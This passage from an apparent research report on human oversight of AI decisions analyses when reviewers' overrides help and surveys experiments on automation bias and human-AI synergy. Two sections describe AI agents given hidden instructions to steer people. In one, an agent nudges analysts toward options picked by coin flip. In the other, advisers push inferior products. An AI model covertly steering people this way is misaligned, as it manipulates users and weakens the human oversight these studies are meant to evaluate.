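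Berger and colleagues compared this with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice, breaks any tie. The tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, but they accepted its right answers 71% of the time. This arrangement caught fewer of the AI's errors, yet its overall accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher. It needed a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The tiebreakers helped much less when people could barely do the task themselves, as with detecting fake hotel reviews.

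Sensitivity also depends on the interface, time and training that reviewers are given. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, point out that problems with any of these can stop people noticing a relevant cue. Asking reviewers to override more often does not fix those problems.

### What happens as systems improve

Reviewer A halts 60% of errors and wrongly reverses 1% of right answers. If those two rates stay fixed, review breaks even when the system's error rate is:

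e = f/(c + f) = 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%

Below that error rate, A does harm. At an error rate of 1%, the system gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong. A corrects 60, spoils 99 and leaves 139 errors. A is no worse at the job, but has fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil. A review requirement introduced when the system was poor can therefore start to cause more errors than it corrects after an upgrade, with no noticeable change in how reviewers work. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled answer, the break-even point drops to about 0.17%.

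Review takes time even when the reviewer never makes a draft worse. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts. Suppose that finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with one that slips through takes ten hours. Checking then saves time overall only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate and checks optimally lets through defects at a rate of about 0.85%, however good the system is. But each tenfold fall in the system's error rate cuts checking time by about 11.5 minutes per draft, as long as the rate stays above the threshold.

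Shorter reviews may thus be reasonable, or they may come from too much trust, and review time alone can't show which. Lijo tested the second possibility on an AI reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about people. When told that the drafting system's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Stopping checks safely also requires good evidence about the system. To show with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 0.85%, someone has to audit 352 drafts and find no defects.

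The break-even calculation assumes that the catch rate stays at 60% as errors become rarer, but it may well fall. In visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, report that students missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells on average when these made up a tenth of the images, even though they knew the proportion. Majority votes of seven people missed even more, because voting amplifies errors when each voter is wrong more often than right. If A's catch rate fell to 40% with no change in false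 overrides, the break-even error rate would rise from 1.6% to 2.4%.

Whether the false override rate would stay the same depends on why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a consistent earlier finding that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report one, while their ability to recognise one changes little. False alarms usually fall along with catches, and this can be a sensible adjustment. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer with A's sensitivity and the best possible threshold would catch 31 of the 100 errors and spoil 11 right answers, leaving about 80 errors. Review can therefore be useful even when the catch rate is low, at least where a missed error is no worse than a spoiled answer.

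That adjustment seems to need feedback, which many reviewers never get. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which the effect disappeared when people did not learn whether they had been right. In some classification tasks the effect reversed, and people stretched a category to include milder examples as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who did this would object to more right answers as the system improved, which is the worst case for the break-even point.

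Boredom can also make reviewers miss errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and sometimes asked whether their minds had been on the task. People missed more targets when targets were rare, even though nobody received feedback, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained most of the difference. Such inattention lowers the catch rate without reducing false overrides. It is less clear that reliable automation causes this inattention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, but *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that mind wandering did not depend on reliability.

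These experiments mostly involve images and short sessions. An official reading case files may behave differently, and the errors left in a more accurate system may be subtler. Regulators should not assume a particular catch rate at low error rates without measuring it.

### Formal conditions for synergy

Synergy is a stricter standard than the one used so far, because the person and the AI together must also beat the person alone. Campagner and colleagues derive exact conditions for it, assuming that whenever the person and the AI independently reach the same answer, that answer stands. If the AI is more accurate than the person, synergy occurs if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person's judgement prevails over it. They call this condition "Human Correction", and under their assumption it is equivalent to override precision above one half. If the person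 is more accurate, the corresponding condition is that the person is wrong in more than half of the cases where they give way to the AI.

Their general theorem drops the assumption that people always keep an answer they share with the AI, since they sometimes abandon it. The first of its two parts is the simple model's requirement that corrections outnumber spoiled answers. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in four of the seven studies they reanalyse, and Human Correction failed in all four.

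Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that overriding only when confident does not guarantee that a reviewer will pass the test. They assume that the person and the machine are both calibrated, so that things either one calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Any fixed rule for turning their two probabilities into a yes or no will then, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one.

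A reviewer's confidence can mislead even when it is well calibrated. Suppose a reviewer considers each of 100 claims 80% likely to be fraudulent, and 80 of them are. The system agrees that 75 are fraudulent, and all 75 are. It disagrees about the other 25, of which only five are fraudulent. The reviewer is perfectly calibrated across the 100 claims, but overriding the system in those 25 cases would correct five decisions and make 20 correct ones wrong. Whether overriding helps depends on how often the reviewer is right when the system disagrees, which their overall track record doesn't show.

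The theorem has one exception, which is that a calibrated person who is completely certain can safely override. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes. In the simple model this makes f zero, so review cannot increase errors at any error rate. The guarantee is weaker in practice because real reviewers who feel certain are sometimes wrong. Still, the theorem only rules out a guarantee. If a reviewer has information about a case that the system lacks, or has learned where the system tends to fail, the two together may still do better than either would alone.

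Meeting the condition for synergy may not be worth much either. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that the usual definition gives only a yes or no. It counts a tiny gain the same as a large one and ignores the effort needed to get it, and an average gain can hide worse decisions for some groups.

### Why comparing busy and idle reviewers misleads

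An organisation that can't calculate precision might instead check whether cases or offices with more review end up with fewer errors. However, they can end up with either more or fewer errors, whatever effect the reviewers have.

Difficult cases attract more review. Suppose there are 9,000 easy cases with a 1% error rate, which nobody checks, and 1,000 hard cases with a 30% error rate, which reviewers do check. The reviewers correct half of the 300 errors and change seven correct answers to wrong ones. The reviewed cases end up with an error rate of 15.7%, compared with 1% for the unreviewed cases. This comparison makes review look harmful, even though it reduced the errors in the hard cases from 300 to 157.

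Differences in system quality cause a similar problem in comparisons between offices. If two offices have reviewers exactly like A, but one office's system is wrong 10% of the time and the other's 2%, the first office overrides 6.9% of decisions and ends with 4.9% errors, while the second overrides 2.2% and ends with 1.8%. The office that overrides more has more errors, even though the reviewers help in both. If instead both systems have a 5% error rate and both offices have a 1% false override rate, but one office's reviewers catch 20% of errors and the other's catch 60%, the office that overrides more has fewer errors. The sign of the correlation between override rates and error rates therefore depends on whether the offices differ more in their systems or in their reviewers.

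Analysts can compare cases of similar recorded difficulty, but this works only to the extent that the record includes what led the reviewer to examine a case more closely. Assigning review at random avoids the problem, because hard cases and bad systems are then equally likely to be in the reviewed or unreviewed group.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Often people can check whether a decision was right for only one of the two possible decisions. If a judge releases a defendant whom the software recommended detaining, the court can later see whether that person offended, but if the judge detains someone whom the software recommended releasing, nobody learns what that person would have done. The same is true when a bank turns down a loan applicant or an employer rejects a candidate.

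Suppose a judge overrides the software 200 times, releasing 100 people it advised detaining and detaining 100 it advised releasing, and that the right decision depends only on whether the defendant would offend if released. Of the 100 people released, 80 do not offend, so those 80 overrides were right. The 100 detentions could all have been right or all wrong, because no one can observe what those people would have done if released. The share of overrides that were right is therefore between 40% and 90%. The judge made more correct decisions than the software only if that share is above 50%, so even perfect records of what happened would not show whether the judge helped.

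Nobody can observe how detained people would have behaved if released. Assuming that they would have behaved like released people with similar files can be wrong, because the judge may have detained them for something that wasn't in the file, such as how they answered a question in court. The assumption leaves out this extra knowledge, which is supposed to justify having a judge. More data of the same kind does not help, because the behaviour of the additional detained people is also unobserved.

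Synergy measures have the same weakness. Ferrario and colleagues point out that they depend on knowing the right answers afterwards, so a reviewer cannot use them at the time to decide whether to trust the system or their own judgement. Tests with known answers are the usual way to estimate c and f directly.

### Where the simple model breaks down

With more than two options, recognising a wrong answer is not enough to correct it, because the reviewer may replace it with another wrong answer. A Polish counsellor who changed a profile, for example, had two others to choose from. If 40 of 100 overrides correct an error, 30 change a right answer to a wrong one and 30 replace one error with another, precision is only 40%, but there are still ten fewer errors. Overrides therefore reduce errors whenever they correct more answers than they spoil, and the one-half threshold for precision no longer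 applies.

The model also treats the system's error rate as independent of review. A developer who expects officials to examine and report failures may test the software more carefully. If that cuts errors from 5% to 3%, review has prevented 200 errors in 10,000 decisions before anyone overrides a decision. Review that deters errors very well could therefore have an override rate near zero. Review can also have the opposite effect. Green argues that the promise of a human check helps agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise defend. Comparing outputs before and after review misses both effects. Detecting them requires comparing whole arrangements with and without reviewers.

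Finally, corrections can improve later versions of the system. A reviewer who barely changes today's error rate may still be valuable if developers learn from the overrides where the software fails. But if developers treat every override as right and precision is below one half, most of those lessons will be wrong. Bias in the labels also carries over to systems trained on them. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on labels from a medical crowdsourcing platform, where people tended to miss rare cancerous cells. When the researchers statistically corrected the labels for this tendency, the resulting classifiers were better at detecting such cells in new images.

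## Laboratory experiments: do people catch the system's mistakes?

Most offices never learn which of a system's outputs were wrong, but researchers running an experiment decide this in advance. They prepare cases with known answers and attach a recommendation to each, making some recommendations wrong. Participants see the case and the recommendation, then give a final answer. The researchers can then calculate both the catch rate and the false override rate.

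The measured harm of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose doctors get 60% of cases right alone, 90% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their score by 50 percentage points compared with right advice, but by only 20 compared with no advice. The other 30 points are the benefit of right advice over working alone. Several prominent experiments have no unaided group, so they can measure only the larger difference.

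In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a flight experiment that compared students who had an automated aid with students who did not. Students with the aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than unaided students did. Both groups faced identical events, so the researchers could attribute the difference to the aid rather than to general carelessness.

Medical researchers have often used a different measure. In a 2012 review, Goddard and colleagues proposed counting the cases in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies across several medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. It also cites a meta-analysis in which faulty decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. The 6% to 11% rates may not be comparable with the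 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, because the 65% covers only the occasions when the aid gave a wrong instruction, while the medical rates can be calculated over a much broader set of cases.

### Pathologists and radiologists

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in 38 of the 560 pairs of estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a bad estimate from the AI.

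However, the 560 pairs are all the combinations of 28 experts and 20 images. They include pairs in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, where bad advice could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one. If the AI was wrong and the expert initially right in, say, 112 pairs, then bad advice misled the experts in about a third of them. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how many.

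Half of the images came with a time limit. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Rosbach and colleagues explain this partly by anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers often measure how far people move towards advice like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

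An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway toward the AI, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, and somewhat more under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway is generally a reasonable response to well-meant advice that is independent of one's own view, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. They also note that people usually move only about 30% of the way. Another weakness of override rates is that they miss this kind of influence. In the example, a log would record the final 50% as a departure from the AI's 60%, although the AI had moved the expert by ten points.

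More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident when working alone. Higher confidence while using the AI was associated with more reliance on it, so an expert's confidence in an AI-assisted estimate is poor evidence that they judged independently.

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong advice had a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The simple model's break-even formula, e = f/(c + f), can be applied to the results.

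| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion (catch rate) | False override rate | System error rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

Experience more than doubled the catch rate but hardly changed the false override rate. Even the very experienced group would have improved on a system only if it was wrong more than 28% of the time, close to the 30% error rate in the last 40 mammograms. The calculation treats all wrong ratings as equally bad, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. It is also of little use for judging a real product with a 2% error rate, because radiologists might behave differently when they rarely see a mistake.

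### Physicians with a corrupted chatbot

Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 for their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference sources and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of the physicians could consult the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

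Three other physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group they were marking. The group with original advice averaged 84.9% and the group with corrupted advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Both averages include three cases in which everyone had uncorrupted advice. If the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the corrupted advice was probably even larger.

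The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), counts the difference between the two groups as automation bias. This seems too broad, because the comparison group had right answers available for the cases in which the other group had wrong ones. A physician who spotted an error, ignored the chatbot and worked the case out alone could still score lower than one who had received the answer. Separating automation bias from the loss of correct advice would need a third group with only the reference sources. The trial does measure how much worse diagnoses get when the advice gets worse and trained physicians are the safeguard, which a hospital needs to know.

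### A classifier that stopped working

The physicians in Pakistan judged a few recommendations one at a time, but reviewers in ordinary work also need to notice when a previously reliable system breaks down. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) tested this with 48 physicians. They classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

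When the system was 90% reliable, a physician who accepted every output would have scored about 90%, so the physicians' own judgement seems to have made the results worse at that stage. When the system was always wrong, every right answer was a correction, so the 58% accuracy is also the catch rate. The physicians overrode most of the system's outputs in that last stage, so their oversight would have looked very active in an override log, even though about 42% of the answers were wrong.

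Only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Even if those 18 had caught every error, they could not have produced the 58% catch rate by themselves, so many of the others must have rejected one output after another without concluding that the system had failed. This is a serious problem if an employer expects its reviewers to report such failures. The researchers recommend that organisations monitor patterns across thousands of decisions instead of relying on individuals to notice them.

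The trial covered one diagnostic skill, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. In the last stage, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. This may have made the sounds harder to classify with or without AI, and could explain some of the fall from 81% to 58%.

### Analysts who followed a coin flip

Professionals also make many choices that, unlike classifying heart sounds, have more than one defensible answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such choices in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published in October 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect an action had. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, to estimate whether an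 advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative had raised productivity and to recommend expanding or ending it.

The analysis required four decisions, which Turner (2026) sets out in *AI advice and expert judgment*. Analysts had to choose, for example, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to count each farm equally or weight it by production. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's German account of the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

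The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, their choices would have matched the coin about half the time by chance. Suppose the agent settles a share d of the decisions and the rest match the coin half the time:

share matching the coin = d + (1 − d)/2

A match rate of 86% gives d = 72%. This agrees with the trial's main estimate that an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

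The 72% is a rate of deference, not an error rate, because both options were defensible. There were no mistakes to catch in these choices, so catch rates and false override rates don't apply. Analysts did nothing wrong by accepting a good argument for a reasonable option, and doing so may even have improved their analyses. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 to 65 minutes.

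But the trial does show that the agent influenced the final recommendations, mainly through the four analytical choices. The coin flips on those choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent's direct push on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. So a manager who signs off only the final recommendation does so after most of it has been settled. The agent influenced human recommendations much as Polish counsellors influenced a score through the answers they entered.

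The analysts' accounts would not have revealed this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the agent's position had been assigned.

The experiment used only one task and an agent instructed to take a side. The analysts knew the method but not the farming business, and nearly a third had two years of experience or less. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An agent without instructions to take a side isn't neutral either, since it made the same five choices in 91% of control runs. If many teams use the same agent, their agreement could look like independent confirmation when it mostly reflects the agent's defaults.

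Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people discuss everyday financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, such as a fitness tracker that locks the buyer into a subscription. These advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 87% of people whose adviser had only the hidden instructions still called it helpful, as did 79% of those whose adviser also used established persuasion techniques. The participants were consumers, not trained reviewers, but the result suggests that satisfaction surveys are poor evidence that people would notice bad advice.

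### Whether better AI makes people try less

If people adjust their effort to how much their input seems to be needed, they could check a system less carefully as it improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this formally. In the model, a person gains less from paying attention as the AI improves, so they put in less effort and the AI begins to replace their judgement. Beyond some point, a better AI can make the combined result of person and AI worse.

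A firm can make more mistakes with a more accurate tool if its recruiters catch fewer of the tool's errors. Suppose one tool is wrong in 15% of cases and the recruiter, knowing this, catches half of its errors without changing any right answers. The remaining error rate is 7.5%. A better tool is wrong in only 10% of cases, but the recruiter relaxes and catches just a tenth of its errors, which leaves an error rate of 9%.

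To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of them algorithmic recommendations. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, according to a description quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). The applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each applicant's actual ability. The magazine Big Think reports that recruiters with the higher-quality AI made worse decisions than those with the lower-quality AI. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice.

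This is some of the better evidence for measuring engagement, since the recruiters who spent more time also made better decisions. But the difference in time came from the quality of the AI, so it doesn't show that recruiters with the good AI would have done better if an employer had made them spend another minute on each résumé. They might have spent the extra minute looking at the same recommendation.

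Collins questions the usual reading and asks whether the collaboration might go better if the human did not pay attention. This is a fair question for a firm deciding whether to require review. The poor performance of recruiters with the good AI is a reason to keep them attentive only if attentive recruiters would outperform that AI working alone. If they would not, the firm should worry about the decisions recruiters changed as well as the ones they accepted without scrutiny.

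*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a smaller study, also found that more output went with less checking. Twenty professionals took a data-science hiring test with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, so an employer counting completed tasks would have ranked some of the least reliable work highest. People with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, and they finished less as a result. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't separate the effect of delegating from differences between the people who delegated more and those who delegated less.

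### Whether AI is to blame

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who research diagnosis, object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If so, a physician who follows a corrupted chatbot might equally follow a mistaken colleague or a misprinted textbook, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the problem. Qazi and colleagues' trial does not test this objection, because no participant received the same errors from a human source.

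In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. The group included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each physician saw eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice.

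Wrong advice made diagnoses much worse whichever label it carried, and the label had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. This supports the objection. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, yet they were no better at resisting it. A reviewer's stated scepticism about AI is therefore weak evidence that they will catch its errors, as the results from Skitka's students had already suggested.

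This support is limited, because a non-significant result does not prove that the label makes no difference. For the physicians outside radiology, the main effect of the label was fairly close to the usual threshold (p = 0.08). The experiment also varied only the label. In practice, as Gaube, Suresh and colleagues point out, physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, while software can show its answer before they start. The objection fits Skitka's missed events less well, because the students who missed them had not received a false statement. The aid was silent, and they had stopped watching the gauges. A human lookout who failed to call out might have had the same effect, but Skitka did not test this.

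The objection that people also miss a colleague's errors matters less for a law that requires human review than for the choice of remedy. A reviewer who misses a system's errors is no more useful if they would have missed a colleague's too. But if the problem is advice in general, teaching people to distrust AI in particular may not achieve much, and replacing the software with a human adviser would not solve it.

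Gaube, Suresh and colleagues also report that physicians varied widely. About 28% of radiologists got both of the cases with wrong advice wrong, and about 28% rejected the wrong advice both times. Among the other physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%. Chance could explain most of the variation among radiologists. If each had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would fail twice and a quarter would succeed twice, which is close to the actual results. Two cases per person are too few to tell a careful reviewer from a lucky one. An employer who plants errors in real work to compare its staff would face the same difficulty.

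### Deciding before seeing the advice

One popular remedy, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people form their own view before they see the system's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion first. In 77% of decisions in Anthropic's trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position.

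Cognitive forcing should have helped most in the last stage of the heart-sound trial, where the system was always wrong and any reduction in deference should have raised accuracy. But physicians who decided first got 52% right in that stage, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65% right. The technique did not improve performance over the whole trial either. With only 48 physicians divided between the groups, the 13-point gap is a rough estimate and need not mean that deciding first does harm. The mismatched cues may also have led physicians to a wrong first answer that they then stuck to. The accuracy of an independent first judgement depends on how well the person can do the task.

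People who answer before seeing the system's answer can still change their minds. In Anthropic's trial, analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent argued for the other one. Switching can be right. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again, and their accuracy rose. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the case twice, as every student did, but a rule that made people keep their first answers would have prevented that gain.

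### Warnings about particular answers

The same team in Pakistan reported a more promising result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups faced deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, then a coloured signal for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

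To set the coloured signal, the software averaged confidence ratings from three language models of different families. According to a copy of the trial's registration on the site Syfrah (2026), the signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100%. Even a green signal came with the standard warnings.

The researchers call this a nudge, but besides encouraging people to pay attention, a red light gives the physician new evidence about which answer is likely to be wrong. In signal detection terms, it can raise sensitivity as well as readiness to object. This probably explains why it could help without a rise in false overrides cancelling the gain. The trial varied the general accuracy figure and the coloured signal together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

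The result may not carry over fully to ordinary use. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and three other models had a good chance of giving different answers. Other models are more likely to make the same errors that a language model makes by itself, and if they did, the light would turn green on a wrong answer. A physician who had learned to trust the light might then check less than one who had never seen it. A trial with naturally occurring errors would show how serious this problem is.

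### Explanations, training and accountability

Explanations have had disappointing results in experiments, although they should help for a similar reason, by letting reviewers see how the system reached its answer and look for the faulty step. The antidepressant experiment that the EDPS cited is one example. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes another, in which hundreds of clinicians used a deliberately biased AI tool to diagnose the cause of patients' acute breathing problems. Their accuracy fell by 11 points even though the tool explained its answers. In the research that Columbia DBMI reports, physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw explanations before forming a view.

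The same article suggests that explanations help most when reviewers already know enough to find fault with them. Physicians tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians were more likely to adopt it as their own. Many review requirements apply to decisions for which staff have little time to learn enough to spot such faults.

Training has a clearer effect, but only on one kind of mistake. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working alone with two-person crews in a flight task and taught some of them about automation bias. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because a wrong instruction on the screen gives a trained person something to check, while a missing alert gives them no prompt. If reviewers see only the cases a system flags, errors in the unflagged cases would probably remain however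 much of this training they received. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had completed the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that trained physicians still lose accuracy when the advice is wrong, but not whether they lose less than untrained ones.

The crews made as many errors of each kind as people working alone. This suggests that adding a second reviewer who sits beside the first and looks at the same screen would not reduce errors. The finding is less relevant to the EU rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that a second opinion is more useful when the person giving it has not seen the AI's answer.

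Experiments on holding people responsible for results have had mixed findings. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites flight simulations in which holding people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, telling them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data. The link may not be causal, since a conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and check more. The experiment gives little reason to think that employers can make people feel accountable by requiring them to answer for their decisions.

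When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A reviewer who types a reason into an override log could make the same mistake in good faith, and an auditor would then read an account of a careful check of evidence that never appeared on the screen.

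## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

The students, physicians and recruiters in these experiments often followed bad advice, but most also received a lot of correct advice. Whether people should review a system depends on how well people and the system perform together across all cases, compared with how well each performs alone. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments that make at least one of these comparisons. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone have combined them in two meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of many studies.

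### How to read Hedges' g

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as the share of images classified correctly, the error in a house-price estimate or the time needed to finish a task. A meta-analysis puts the results on a common scale by dividing each difference by the spread of participants' scores. Both meta-analyses use a version called Hedges' g, which includes a small correction for small samples:

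g ≈ (average score together − average baseline score) / standard deviation of scores

A positive g means the person and the AI together did better than the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Suppose people working alone get 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A g of 0.5 then means that people with the AI average 75%. If the standard deviation were 4 points, the same g would mean a gain of only 2 points, so you need to know the standard deviation to convert g into a number of errors prevented. The baseline matters even more, because the same experiment can give a positive g when people with the AI are compared with people alone, and a negative g when they are compared with the AI alone.

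### The 2024 and 2026 meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Few of these experiments used generative AI such as chatbots. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

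The newer analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 effects from 420 papers. AI agents search for the papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers, and they repeat the process as new studies appear. In the results as of 26 October 2026, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The pattern is the same as in 2024, although the two analyses have almost no studies in common.

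The −0.35 estimate is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 effects, from 54 of the 451 experiments, include a score for the AI alone. Most researchers who study generative AI test whether it helps people but never test it by itself, and those who do may choose different kinds of task. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the estimate shrank to −0.20.

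The method also makes synergy slightly harder to find than it should be. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will usually score higher by chance, and that score becomes the baseline. This bias matters most in small experiments and shrinks when one of the two is clearly better.

The gain over people working alone may also be overestimated because researchers left disappointing results unpublished. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can be a sign of this. A standard method for estimating how many studies are missing found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not think this rules out the problem.

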